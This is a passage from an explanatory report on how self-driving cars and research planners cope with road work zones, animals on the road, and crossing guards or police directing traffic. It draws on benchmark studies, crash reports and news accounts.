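The way the team built the dataset suggests that the low scores reflect trouble classifying equipment more than trouble detecting it. To save time, the team used Detic to outline objects in its own Pittsburgh images, then discarded Detic's labels because so many were wrong. Detic evidently found plenty of the equipment but was much worse at naming it. The large gain from training is good evidence for the missing-data explanation, at least for single objects.

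A detector that scores 30 still makes many errors. The measure requires outlines to fit closely, and under a looser standard the trained detector scored 48.3. It scored 43.8 on large objects but only 16.0 on small ones, which are usually the distant ones that matter at freeway speed.

Ghosh and colleagues also found evidence that misses cluster. They trained a detector on one city, adapted it to the others using unlabelled images, and compared it with a detector trained on labelled images from every city. On the looser measure, the adapted detector scored 5.4 points lower for cones, 12.6 for drums, 13.8 for barricades and 20.7 for vertical panels, whose appearance varies from city to city. A car that is new to a city may therefore miss most of a row of panels. The overall score rose by 7.4 points as the team added labelled images from more cities. This supports the view of Motional's Laura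 Major that a company can collect data in a new city and retrain, although somebody has to label the data.

Signs were harder to read at a distance. An existing text reader got 56% of the words on work-zone signs right, but only 13% on signs that covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping and enlarging the small signs raised that to about 34%. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 50-degree view, which is roughly what these phone cameras recorded, a sign 1.2 metres across shrinks to 32 pixels at about 77 metres. A car at 65 mph needs 85 metres to stop. A robotaxi's cameras have far more pixels, so a sign would shrink to that size farther away, but good cameras don't guarantee that the software will recognise a sign, as the Phoenix cars that drove past ramp-closure signs show.

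### Joining the objects into a boundary

Sahu and colleagues tested the second step directly. They laid out work zones in the CARLA driving simulator, following transport-authority designs, and trained a network called BF++ to draw lane boundaries, work-zone boundaries and a drivable path. They used about 126,000 simulated frames from two towns for training, then tested the network on other frames from those towns and on 11,729 frames from four towns not used in training.

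They scored the boundaries with F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted boundaries that are real) and recall R (the share of real boundaries that the network finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A predicted boundary counted as correct if it lay within half a metre of the true one on average.

| BF++ version, per Sahu and colleagues | Work-zone boundaries, familiar towns | Work-zone boundaries, new towns | Lane boundaries, familiar towns | Lane boundaries, new towns |
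|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.715 | 0.174 | 0.972 | 0.515 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.721 | 0.164 | 0.971 | 0.495 |

In new towns, the network lost about three-quarters of its score for work-zone boundaries. Weak sensors probably don't explain the drop, because the simulated sensors were the same in every town and adding lidar made almost no difference. The network had probably learned what closures look like in two particular towns.

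In one of the new towns, the researchers lowered the minimum confidence for a boundary to count, from 0.30 to 0.03. The score rose from 0.08 to 0.36, although the network's curves had not changed. The network had drawn many of the right boundaries but assigned them almost no confidence. A planner that multiplies the penalty for entering a closed lane by the probability that the lane is closed, as in the previous section's calculation, would have given those boundaries very little weight. Someone who saw such a car enter the lane could reasonably call it a failure of recognition or of priorities.

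Lidar helped slightly on real roads. After more training on three recorded drives, the team tested BF++ on a fourth, recorded at night. The camera version scored 0.509 for work-zone boundaries and the lidar version 0.549. Both scored 0.990 for the path, which is odd given how poorly they detected the boundaries that define it. The likely reason is that the recorded route was easy, and a driver who keeps going straight past a closed lane doesn't need to understand the closure. A good path score on easy roads can therefore hide a weakness that appears only when the original path leads into the work zone.

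### Recognising approach, entry and exit

A car ought to slow before it reaches the workers, so it needs to know where a zone begins. Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*, built a camera system that assigns each moment of a drive to one of four phases: outside, approaching, inside or exiting. A detector trained on ROADWork looks for equipment. When it finds enough, a second model compares the whole image with the phrase "active construction site". The system then smooths the combined confidence over time,

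Sₜ = 0.3Cₜ + 0.7Sₜ₋₁

where Cₜ is the confidence in the current frame and S is the running value. It enters the "inside" phase when S rises above 0.70 and leaves when S falls below 0.45, so one bad frame can't make it flicker between the two.

On 490 ROADWork video sequences, the system found 96.5% of the periods inside a work zone. But any overlap with a prediction counted as finding the period, and almost a third of the predicted periods were false. On a stricter measure, which divides the time that the prediction and the human label share by the total time that either covers, the system scored 0.47 for "inside", 0.11 for "approaching" and 0.09 for "exiting".

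The predicted moment of entry was early or late by an average of 4.7 seconds. At 65 mph that is about 137 metres, more than half the length of a freeway taper. The researchers point to uncertainty about where a work zone begins, since people who label videos can disagree about whether it starts at the first warning sign or the first cone. Smoothing does not explain the error, because with a steady confidence of 0.8, S passes 0.70 after six frames, or a fifth of a second of video.

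They also tested whether the system could read temporary speed limits, using 35 minutes of footage from their own driving. It recognised 21 of 39 signs, misread none and gave one false alarm. It missed signs mainly in night rain or heavy fog, and weak sensors are enough to explain those misses. In nine of the ten clips it still recognised at least one sign, which is often all a driver needs. It also read the speed limit on all three electronic message boards that the camera captured clearly, but it could not reliably read the other four, which looked blurred or partly blank. The lamps on these boards flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera that records an image row by row can catch some of them while they are off.

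### Finding the temporary path

Ghosh and colleagues used the recorded videos to work out the path a human driver took through each zone, then trained a network to predict it. About 75% of its predicted paths were within half a degree of the real one, compared with 67% when the part of the network that labels the scene had not trained on work zones. But 7% were off by more than two degrees. If the error is sideways, two degrees amounts to 2.1 metres at a distance of 60 metres, which is more than half the width of a lane. The network had also learned to follow the vehicle in front, which works well unless that vehicle is a construction truck turning into the closed lane.

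In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six planners based on vision-language models on the same task. Three were general models, including GPT-4o, and three were built for driving. The researchers measured errors in pixels because ROADWork lacks accurate distances. They counted a prediction as a failure if it was more than 50 pixels off on average and more than 100 pixels off at its end. Each planner failed on most of its predictions in at least 70% of the scenes.

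To find out why, the team turned each failed scene into a graph of the objects and their positions, used software to group similar graphs, and sorted those groups by hand into eight patterns. They also built a fix called REACT-Drive. For each past failure, a vision-language model writes the rule that applies, such as which side to pass on, and a short program that computes a better path. The system checks the program against the path the human driver took. When the car meets a similar scene, it runs the stored program instead of reasoning from scratch.

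| Failure pattern, per Liao and colleagues | Correct response | Average error at end of path, six planners (pixels) | With REACT-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cones or drums on the pavement beside the road | Stay in lane | 318 | 122 |
| Dead end | Turn away from the works | 550 | 110 |
| Large work vehicle | Pass around it | 238 | 118 |
| Borrowed lane | Go around, then return | 326 | 38 |
| Shifted lane | Follow the shift, then re-centre | 392 | 146 |
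| Overreaction to signs | Follow the sign, then re-centre | 308 | 83 |
| Speeding up through the exit | Follow the car in front | 329 | 69 |
| Turn inside the zone | Turn through the zone in lane | 514 | 127 |

Two of the patterns are false alarms, in which planners treated cones on the pavement as a road closure and some reacted too strongly to signs. The planners did worst at dead ends and turns, where the correct path differs most from driving straight.

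Collision rates in this study are a poor guide to how well the planners interpreted the scene. SimLingo, one of the driving models, made some of the largest errors, but its paths hit objects in fewer than 10% of cases for every pattern. A path can be badly wrong without hitting anything, for example if it follows a closed lane that happens to be empty.

REACT-Drive clearly helped, but Liao and colleagues overstate how well it works. Its average errors, 55 pixels along the path and 102 at the end, are still slightly above their own thresholds for failure. They also credit that result to the model Qwen2.5 in one table, but in another they credit it to GPT-4o and give Qwen2.5 an error of 86 pixels. Qwen2.5 on its own had an average error of 146 pixels over the eight patterns, so REACT-Drive reduced the error by a factor of either 2.7 or 1.7, depending on which table is correct, rather than the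 threefold improvement they report.

Two of their side experiments bear on whether more data would be enough. In the first, they stored repairs for some patterns but not for turns, then tested the system on turns. Storing more of the other patterns reduced the error at the end of the path from 703 pixels with one pattern to 275 with all seven, but that was still more than twice the 127 pixels the system achieved once it had examples of turns. In the second, ordinary retraining of Qwen2.5 on ROADWork increased its error to about 200 pixels.

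A later study contradicts that second result, which looks like strong evidence against the missing-data explanation. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained a newer and smaller Qwen model on 801 ROADWork clips and tested it on 110 others. Training only on recorded paths cut its average error by a third, from 18.1 pixels to 12.1. These errors are much smaller than Liao's partly because the model received the first five points of each path. The earlier team may have retrained its model badly.

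Jiang and colleagues, one of whom works for the carmaker Xiaomi, also wanted to know whether reasoning would help further. They had a language model write a short explanation for each human driver's decision, using a list of the cones, barriers and other objects that detectors had found in the scene. They then trained their planner in stages:

| Training, per Jiang and colleagues | Average error (pixels) | Paths that hit an obstacle |
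|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths only | 12.10 | 14.7% |
| Plus written reasoning | 11.87 | 12.3% |
| Plus a declared steering action | 11.01 | 11.5% |
| Plus a reward for steering as declared | 10.68 | 7.0% |

Jiang and colleagues credit reasoning with a 9% reduction in error, but written explanations alone reduced it by only 2%. The rest came after the model also had to declare an action, such as "steer left", before it produced a path. The team never tested the declared action without the explanations, so the action label alone may account for most of the reduction. The final stage rewarded the model only for matching its path to its declared action, yet this cut collisions by more than a third. Both sets of clips came from the same cities, so the test doesn't show whether the reasoning carries over to unfamiliar equipment.

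### From predicted paths to driving

All of these path tests used recorded images. If a predicted path drifts left, the next image still comes from where the human driver was, so errors never build up. Each test also counts only one path per recording as correct, so a safe alternative is scored as a mistake.

Sahu and colleagues avoided both problems by letting the software drive in the simulator. On 228 routes, BF++ with lidar earned a driving score of 64.5 out of 100, against 60.5 for SimLingo, and had 47 collisions to SimLingo's 71. But SimLingo completed more routes perfectly, 87 to 76. When the researchers analyzed a subset of the routes, they found that the difference in driving score could have been due to chance. BF++ also had a separate lidar to control its braking, even in the "camera" version. Its normal top speed was about 20 mph, so the result provides little evidence of how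 it would handle a freeway closure.

The "real vehicle" experiments that Liao and colleagues advertise consisted of 100 images from 15 work zones. Two of the researchers drew the correct paths on the images. REACT-Drive never controlled a car, because the team considered that too dangerous.

In 2019 the US Department of Transportation funded a Pennsylvania project to test automated vehicles in work zones in simulation, on a closed track and then on public roads. Carnegie Mellon and Penn State were among the partners. The plans included coatings to make barrels and lane markings easier to detect, as well as detailed maps and radio links. On a track, a team can change the markings without moving the barrels and see which the car follows. Sahu and colleagues describe an earlier rule-based system that switched between following the map, the painted lanes and the work-zone boundary, and worked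 only if it identified the right one to follow.

Track tests include too few runs to measure rare failures. The previous section's rough estimate, based on a guess about Waymo's autumn record, was one failure in 360 closures. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less often than that, a team would need nearly 1,080 successful runs in a row.

The benchmark scores also don't measure how a commercial fleet would perform. ROADWork consists mostly of phone images taken in daylight and good weather. A robotaxi has lidar, tracks objects over many frames, and can compare the road with a stored map, which may already include the closure if someone has published it. Waymo says its cars encounter about twice as many construction zones in a day as ROADWork contains. The company's private data should make its detectors much better than the public ones, but the public tests can't show how much better,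 or whether its software is any more reliable at joining cones into boundaries in a city it has just entered. To answer that, Waymo would have to publish the distance at which its cars first treat a lane as closed, measured at closures unlike those in their training data.

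## Animals on the road

Animals are harder to study than traffic cones because they are often small, seldom appear in recorded drives and may run out from behind a parked car. Most of what outsiders know about how self-driving cars handle animals therefore comes from collisions. To learn from a collision, outsiders need to know whether the software detected the animal, whether the car braked, and whether any car could have stopped in time. Few published accounts cover all three.

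### Kangaroos and the flat road

In June 2017, David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said that kangaroos confused the company's Large Animal Detection system, a driver-assistance feature that watched for deer, elk and caribou. Matthews (2017) quotes him as saying that a kangaroo in mid-air looks farther away than it is, then looks closer when it lands. According to Just Auto, Volvo had been testing self-driving prototypes in a nature reserve near Canberra since late 2015.

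The system used the ground as its reference for distance. If a camera is h metres above a flat road, the point where an animal's feet appear in the image gives the distance d. But if the feet are u metres off the ground, the camera's line of sight past them meets the road farther away, and the software calculates

d′ = d × h / (h − u)

To a camera 1.3 metres above the road, a kangaroo 30 metres away and 0.6 metres off the ground appears to be 56 metres away. When it lands about a third of a second later, the estimated distance returns to 30 metres, as if the animal had moved towards the car at more than 70 metres per second.

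According to The Drive, Volvo missed the error in Sweden because it had tested with moose, which stay roughly level with the ground. The camera recorded the kangaroo well enough, but the system's distance calculation assumed that animals stay on the ground, so more footage of moose would not have helped. Pickett also said that a kangaroo changes shape when it sits, stands or moves, and more pictures probably would help with that problem. Lidar measures distance directly, so a hop cannot mislead it in this way, and Volvo's trouble with kangaroos is weak evidence about present-day robotaxis.

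### A dog, a deer and a cat

At 10:56 am on 21 May 2023, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a small dog that ran into the street. Waymo said its system correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*). The company's report to NHTSA, republished on a robotaxi-tracking site, gives the car's speed as 23 mph and the weather as cloudy (Platform Aeronaut, 2023, *NHTSA SGO crash report*). A test driver was at the wheel and, according to Futurism, did not see the dog.

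A car travelling at 23 mph needs about 14 metres to stop, given the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier. Waymo did not say how far away the dog was when it appeared, and its federal report did not mention braking, so nobody outside the company can check whether the collision was unavoidable. If Waymo's account is right, the perception software worked correctly and the grey sky made no difference. In that case, the car could have avoided the dog only by driving more slowly past places where one might run out.

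In October 2024 a Tesla owner posted dashcam video of his car hitting a deer on a highway at night. He said that FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was engaged. The car didn't brake or swerve, and it kept going after the collision, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla “Full Self Driving” Drives Through Small Deer* (2024). The Drive noted that the recording shows no human intervention either.

Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, suggested in Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* that the software had failed to detect the deer reliably. The deer was small and grey, stood on grey pavement and lined up with the road markings. Mitra and William Riggs of the University of San Francisco both thought that Tesla might also have trained its network on too few examples of deer from that angle. The video is not enough to distinguish between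 these explanations.

The owner complained that the same car made a dozen false stops a day. If so, Tesla would have had to improve the car's perception to reduce both deer collisions and false stops. Letting the car brake on less evidence would save more deer but cause more false stops, and requiring more evidence would do the reverse.

Dan O'Dowd, a persistent critic of FSD, argued that the deer was as big as a small child, so the car might hit a child too. That doesn't follow if the network was trained on too few pictures of deer, because driving datasets contain far more people than deer. But if the software missed a solid object of that size altogether, his comparison is reasonable.

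The San Francisco cat is the best documented of the three. KitKat, who lived at a shop in the Mission District, died shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025. Waymo first said, in a statement published by Mission Local (2025), that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". In December, Mission Local released security-camera video showing the cat under the car, near its front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car left.

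Waymo had already given NHTSA a fuller account in November. According to Platform Aeronaut's copy of that account, the cat walked over from the pavement while passengers were boarding and sat partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched and appeared to reach for it, and the cat moved farther under. The car then pulled away, and its rear right tyre hit the cat at 5 mph. A Waymo spokeswoman later said the company had viewed the car's footage shortly after the death, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, so describing the cat as having "darted" was careless at best.

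The car only had to stay where it was, so braking distance is irrelevant here. The software may never have detected the cat, or it may have stopped tracking the cat once it was out of the sensors' view. It may also have kept track of the cat, and the planner moved the car anyway. Waymo has not disclosed which happened.

A witness wanted the company to put sensors under its cars. Riggs pointed out that the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had a similar gap, with no camera underneath. A cheaper fix might be for the software to keep the car stopped when an animal has gone under it and has not been seen coming out. The software would need some way to end the wait, or the car could sit at the kerb indefinitely after a cat had slipped out unseen on the other side.

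### Counting the collisions

NHTSA's crash reports have a category for collisions with animals. Besides the 2023 dog and KitKat, Waymo's reports include these ten:

| Place and month | Local time | What Waymo reported |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April 2022 | 11:30 pm | Cat entered from the kerb; car hit it (24 mph) and braked |
| Phoenix, June 2024 | 4:37 am | Apparent cat ran in from the left; rear side of the car hit it (35 mph) |
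| Phoenix, May 2025 | 9:14 am | Animal came out from in front of a parked vehicle |
| Paradise Valley, Arizona, May 2025 | 8:50 am | Cat entered the lane; collision with an animal and then an SUV (0 mph) |
| Austin, September 2025 | 2:45 am | Animal came out from in front of a parked vehicle |
| Austin, September 2025 | 11:34 pm | Apparent cat came out from behind a parked vehicle |
| San Francisco, November 2025 | 8:17 pm | Car hit an animal in its lane (20 mph) |
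| Burlingame, California, May 2026 | 1:03 am | Deer ran in from the right (48 mph); a truck towed the car |
| Los Angeles, May 2026 | 1:15 pm | Animal ran in from the kerb; car slowed but hit it |
| San Francisco, June 2026 | 11:18 pm | Dog came out between parked cars; car slowed and steered left (16 mph) |

Seven of the ten cases happened between 8 pm and 5 am. That is not enough to show that Waymo's cars see animals poorly in the dark, because cats and deer are often active at night and Waymo does not break down its mileage by hour. In four cases the animal came from beside a parked vehicle. Waymo wrote that the car slowed in the Los Angeles case and in the June 2026 San Francisco case, but the reports are short, and the cars may have braked in other cases without Waymo mentioning it.

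In late 2025, the No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* reported at least 14 animal collisions since mid-2021, with five deaths. The group campaigns for animal welfare and wants new laws for driverless cars. If its count is right, the three cases from 2026 bring the total to at least 17.

A simple search of the federal data can count the same animal twice. Transdev, a contractor, filed its own report on the dog that Waymo's car killed in 2023. Undercounting is probably the bigger problem. When a car of mass M moving at speed v hits an animal of mass m that ends up moving with it, the car loses

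Δv = v × m / (M + m)

A 2,300-kilogram car that hits a 4.5-kilogram cat at 35 mph slows by about 0.07 mph, which a passenger would hardly feel. Waymo (2025) judged that three collisions with small animals, including one in Phoenix in June 2024, had changed its cars' speed by less than 1 mph. A driverless car that fails to detect a cat may also fail to detect the collision.

Outsiders often depend on witnesses to learn of these collisions. A Waymo hit a dog in San Francisco on 30 November 2025, which is probably the November case in the table. The Frisc wrote that the collision would have gone unnoticed without social media and news reports. The city doesn't count the animals that human drivers kill either. Its animal-control agency puts the number in the hundreds each year, according to a second article in the AI Incident Database.

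Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" on 12 October 2026 (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*). Waymo has roughly 4,000 driverless cars, which run around the clock. Tesla's Austin fleet was down to about 17 cars in August, and in early October its service ended at 11 pm each night (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*). With so few cars and no late-night service, Tesla's fleet could kill far fewer pets than Waymo's even if each of its cars were worse at avoiding them.

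### Few pictures and few laser points

In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues published in 2020, annotators drew about 1.17 million boxes around objects. Only 787 of those boxes, or 0.07%, contain animals, compared with about 208,000 for adult pedestrians and 98,000 for traffic cones. The annotators labelled two frames per second in each 20-second scene, so a single dog could account for up to 40 boxes. The dataset's standard detection test doesn't score animals, so failing to detect them doesn't lower a detector's ranking.

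General photo collections fill part of the gap. COCO has ten animal categories, including dogs, cats, zebras and giraffes, but no deer or kangaroos. Its photos are also more likely to show a cat indoors and close up than on a dark road 50 metres away. Companies have much larger private collections, but they don't publish how many animals these contain.

Small animals also give lidar little to work with. Suppose the laser pulses are 0.1° apart horizontally and 0.2° apart vertically. At 50 metres, they land about 9 centimetres apart across and 17 centimetres apart up and down. A cat 45 centimetres long and 30 centimetres tall, seen from the side, returns about five points in each of one or two rows, so roughly 5 to 10 in all. The general estimate is

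N ≈ wh / (d²αβ)

where w and h are the animal's length and height, d is its distance, and α and β are the two angles in radians. An adult pedestrian at 50 metres returns more than 50 points, and a kitten 20 centimetres long and 15 tall returns about two. Software that discards stray points as spray or exhaust could easily discard the kitten.

The cat returns only about three lidar points at 85 metres, the stopping distance from 65 mph, but more than 80 at 16 metres, the stopping distance from 25 mph. Sparse lidar data is therefore mainly a problem at freeway speeds and can't by itself explain most of the city collisions in the table.

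A camera-only car faces a different limit, which is seeing animals that blend into a dark road. In early October 2026, Musk said that Tesla's main remaining task at night in Austin was to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". He still thinks cameras can do it. In *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter quotes his claim that cameras see very well in the dark "when the AI is doing the photon count".

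Under street lamps, the camera in the earlier worked example collected about 100 photons per pixel, with random noise of about 10. If the kitten is 5% brighter than the road, each pixel differs by only 5 photons, which is less than the noise. But at 30 metres the kitten covers about 160 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 50-degree view. Added together, those pixels differ from the same area of road by about six times their combined noise, enough for good software to detect a patch.

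The software still has to determine what the patch is. Oil stains, repairs and shadows can easily differ from the surrounding tarmac by more than 5%, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable. Lidar can help by distinguishing a kitten from a flat stain. Tesla could instead look for movement or for eyes that reflect the headlights, but neither cue helps much with a kitten that sits still and faces away. By 12 October, Musk was promoting an update meant to detect animals at night.

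Some animals are hidden until it is too late for the robotaxi to brake. A dog running at 8 metres per second from behind a parked car, 2 metres to the side of the robotaxi's path, reaches that path in a quarter of a second. A robotaxi that takes half a second to react will not have begun to brake by then. It can't forecast the movement of an animal that no sensor has detected, and forecasts are unreliable even for an animal in plain view, since a dog that has nearly crossed may turn back for its owner.

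### Something solid, name unknown

A detector trained on a fixed list of categories has no label for an animal outside the list. In 2022 Li, Chen and colleagues tested detectors on *CODA*, a collection of 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects per scene, some of them animals. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved an average recall of no more than 12.8%. This measure also penalises boxes that fit loosely, so the detectors may have noticed more objects than the figure suggests, but the result was still poor. A detector designed to find unfamiliar objects was also unreliable.

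Later methods do much better on a related test, *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, which Chan, Lis and colleagues introduced in 2021. In this test, software must mark every pixel that belongs to something outside the usual driving categories. *RbA*, a 2023 method by Nayal and colleagues, marks a pixel as unknown when it fits none of the categories the network was trained to recognize. Several methods have since scored above 90 out of 100 for average precision on the test's unusual objects.

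These scores somewhat overstate the software's ability. The test has only about 100 images of this kind, and many of the objects are large or close. Some of the best versions also train on objects cut out of COCO photographs, including animals, so a sheep in the test is not entirely unlike their training data.

A car can also look for occupied space without trying to recognise objects, as Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night* suggests in its point that a car must notice that something is in the road, whatever it looks like. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each is occupied. If successive readings are independent and each multiplies the odds by r, then after n readings

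odds = (starting odds) × rⁿ

With even starting odds and r = 1.5, one reading gives a probability of 60%, and ten give 98%. A few weak lidar returns can therefore add up to strong evidence of a cat sitting still. A dog running at 8 metres per second crosses a 20-centimetre cell in a fortieth of a second, too fast for many readings to accumulate, so the software must also estimate how the occupied space is moving. In 2022, Tesla presented a network of this sort that estimates which cells are occupied from camera images alone.

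This would have been enough for the deer, since a car should brake for any solid object of that size in its lane. It isn't enough for smaller things. An empty plastic bag and a small dog may fill the same number of cells, but the car can drive over the bag. A pigeon will usually fly off if the car carries on at a steady speed, while a dog is unpredictable and a child may be running after it. If the planner receives only "something solid, 30 centimetres tall", it has to treat all three the same way, so it will either brake unnecessarily for bags or fail to brake for dogs.

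### Whether to brake

Even a car that recognised every animal perfectly would have to decide how hard to brake. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 45 mph, followed one second behind by a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes at 6 m/s² for a cat and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 20 mph. If the robotaxi brakes at half that rate and the driver behind still brakes at 6 m/s², they avoid a collision with about 13 metres to spare. But the robotaxi then needs 67 metres to stop instead of 34, which may kill the cat.

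Waymo's report from Paradise Valley may describe a similar case. The recorded speed of 0 mph suggests that the Waymo car had stopped for the cat when the SUV became involved. In a similar example from Mitra, a foam cooler falls off a truck on a busy highway while another vehicle is tailgating the driverless car.

A planner that weighs costs, as in the closed-lane example, brakes hard when

p × D > q × R

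where p is the probability that it will otherwise hit an animal, D is the penalty for doing so, q is the added risk of a rear-end collision and R is the penalty for that. If engineers set R at 1,000 times D, a car that is certain to hit a cat will brake hard only when q is below 0.1%. Better sensors can improve p and q, but they can't supply D. Somebody has to decide how much risk to people a cat's life is worth.

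In 2017, Germany's government-appointed ethics commission held that designers must let a car harm animals or property if this prevents injury to people. That rule doesn't settle whether a car should brake for an animal when braking carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a minor rear-end collision. Deer are an easier case because hitting one can injure the people in the car, so braking is often safer for those people as well as for the deer.

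Developers have published little about their own choices. Volvo's manuals list dogs and cats among the animals its large-animal system does not respond to. Waymo's reports describe cars slowing or steering to "yield" to an animal but give no rule for how hard they will brake. Tesla has made its choice partly by keeping its Austin cars off the road late at night while it works on detecting pets. Engineers make an ethical decision when they set the penalties, although Riggs says that the cars make none and take whichever path is most likely to avoid a collision. Mitra wants companies to discuss the cars' objectives in public.

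Robotaxis have an advantage over most human drivers when braking for animals, because their sensors constantly monitor the road behind them. A planner could brake as hard as possible for a cat when nobody is following, and more gently when somebody is. Waymo has not disclosed whether its planner does this.

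## Crossing guards, flaggers and police officers

A self-driving car has to obey crossing guards, not just avoid hitting them as it would an animal. The same is true of construction flaggers, police officers and other traffic directors, meaning people who control traffic by hand. Of these, Chafkin's 2022 list included only crossing guards. Researchers have seldom tested how cars respond to guards in particular, so much of the evidence comes from encounters with police.

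### From a raised hand to a stopped car

The car first has to detect the person, even if a parked van hides everything below the vest, and then recognise the person's role. Guards in Oakland, California, wear high-visibility uniforms, carry an official stop paddle and blow a whistle before stepping into the road, according to the City of Oakland's *The OakDOT Crossing Guard Program*. None of these cues proves that someone is a guard, because cyclists wear the same colours and a sports teacher may carry a whistle. Koopman's example of two stop signs, one fixed in the ground and one in a worker's hand, shows how much can depend on recognising the person's role.

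Next, the software has to follow the gesture over time. An officer who wants a car to back up may repeatedly push both palms towards it and draw them back. In a single video frame, that looks the same as "stop". The software also has to work out who the gesture is meant for. An officer in the middle of a junction may hold back one stream of cars with her left hand while waving another through with her right. Drivers in both streams can see both hands, and they tell which hand applies to them by the direction of her face and shoulders.

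The planner must then let the instruction override the traffic light, the lane markings and the stored map. Finally, the car has to keep obeying "stop" after the guard turns to check on the children or a truck passes between her and the car. But the instruction also has to expire at some point, or the car will stay stopped after she has left.

Police in San Francisco encountered the memory problem in 2022, when they stopped a driverless car for driving at night without headlights. In their survey of such incidents, *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) recount that the car moved forward after the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. Its owner, Cruise, said the car had moved to a safer spot. A human driver would normally stay put until the officer had finished.

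If each of these six steps succeeds 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all six succeed 0.97⁶, or about 83%, of the time. The car therefore mishandles about one instruction in six. Real errors are not independent, but a company could still report a good score for each step while its car often mishandles instructions.

### The duty to obey

California's Vehicle Code makes it an offence to wilfully ignore a uniformed police officer's directions, or to disregard a school crossing guard who is wearing official insignia and helping someone cross. It also forbids disobeying a person who directs traffic around roadworks. Drivers must follow traffic lights unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. Texas law also forbids drivers to wilfully disobey a police officer or a school crossing guard on duty.

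Because California's law refers to uniforms and insignia, recognising the person's role is part of the legal test. The word "wilfully" is hard to apply to software, since a car that misreads a gesture has not refused to obey it. Traffic law has also been awkward to enforce against driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn but issued no citation because there was no driver to cite. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) also reported that a new state law would let officers cite the operators of driverless cars from July 2026.

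### What 30 crossing guards remembered

In May 2024 the television station NBC Bay Area surveyed 30 crossing guards at more than 20 San Francisco schools. Nearly one in four reported at least one close call with a driverless Waymo in a crosswalk in the previous year. Theresa Dorn, who had been a guard for 11 years, described three close calls. Other guards preferred the robotaxis to human drivers. One said "they stop better than people", and another had almost been hit by parents but never by a driverless car.

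SFist, a local news site, reported that about eight guards had had close calls and noted that nobody had confirmed the incidents. Seven fits "nearly one in four" better. If the station had picked its 30 guards at random, seven would imply that between 12% and 41% of the city's roughly 170 guards had had a close call. Dorn's experience probably wasn't unique, but the survey can't establish how common such experiences were.

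It also can't establish whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than human drivers, because nobody counted how many cars of each kind passed the guards. Guards who praised the cars and guards who feared them both lacked those counts. Suppose Waymos make up 2% of the traffic at a crossing, and a guard has one close call a year with a Waymo and three with human drivers. She could truthfully call human drivers the bigger problem, yet each passing Waymo would be about 16 times as likely as a human-driven car to cause a close call. If Waymos made up a large enough share of the traffic, the same number of close calls would mean that each Waymo was less likely to cause one.

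Relying on memory is another weakness. People remember a frightening driverless car better than one of many impatient parents, and they may think an incident from 18 months ago happened within the past year.

The definition of a close call is more informative than the percentage. According to NBC Bay Area, it meant that the guard had to rush out of the way or the car had to brake abruptly. A car that brakes abruptly has detected something in front of it, so it may have recognised the guard late or expected her to keep walking to the far kerb. A guard who jumps clear cannot know whether the car would have stopped. Dorn said the cars "did not recognize me in the intersection", but she could see only that they kept coming, not whether they had recognised her.

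Waymo told the station that it couldn't explain the incidents without their dates and locations. It declined to give an interview or say how often its cars had close calls, which neither state nor federal rules required it to report. Its statement said that it designed its system to give pedestrians enough time and space that they needn't hurry. That describes how the cars treat pedestrians in general, but a car can give a crossing guard plenty of room and still drive off while her paddle is up.

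The station also obtained the complaints about driverless cars that California's DMV received in 2023. About 30% of the 200 or more complaints concerned crosswalks. About a dozen of those, or one in five, involved Waymo, and most of the rest involved Cruise.

City officials met Waymo that August but did not let the guards' union representative, Joel Kamisher, attend. They also added driverless cars to the guards' training for the first time. Kamisher said the trainers told guards to make sure a driverless car had stopped completely before they stepped out, and to report any close encounter. The first tip is sensible, though the law requires the car to wait for the guard. Prompt reports would help more, because they would supply the dates and places that Waymo said it lacked.

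### A one-way street in Texas

On 1 April 2026 a Waymo drove the wrong way past Cambridge Elementary School in Alamo Heights, a small city inside San Antonio, while parents were dropping off their children. KSAT's *Waymo car goes wrong way in Alamo Heights school zone, concerns parents* (2026) describes a video of the car driving between two rows of vehicles facing the other way. Pam Antal, who supplied the video, said that a police officer at the crosswalk tried to direct the car away from the students and the one-way street. Another parent said in KSAT's *Parents want human intervention after Waymo drives wrong-way* (2026) that the car "evaded and went around the cop". She had been in the crosswalk with her daughter and had to back out.

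The car seems to have made two mistakes. Townsend Avenue is one-way only from 7 to 9 am and from 2 to 4 pm, and signs along the street give those hours. The car either missed the signs, failed to apply the hours, or followed a stored map that showed a two-way street. Then, if the parents are right, it disobeyed the officer who was there to catch such errors. Since it drove around him, it had presumably detected him, but as an obstacle and not as someone it had to obey. Waymo hasn't published the car's logs, so the parents' accounts are the only basis for this explanation.

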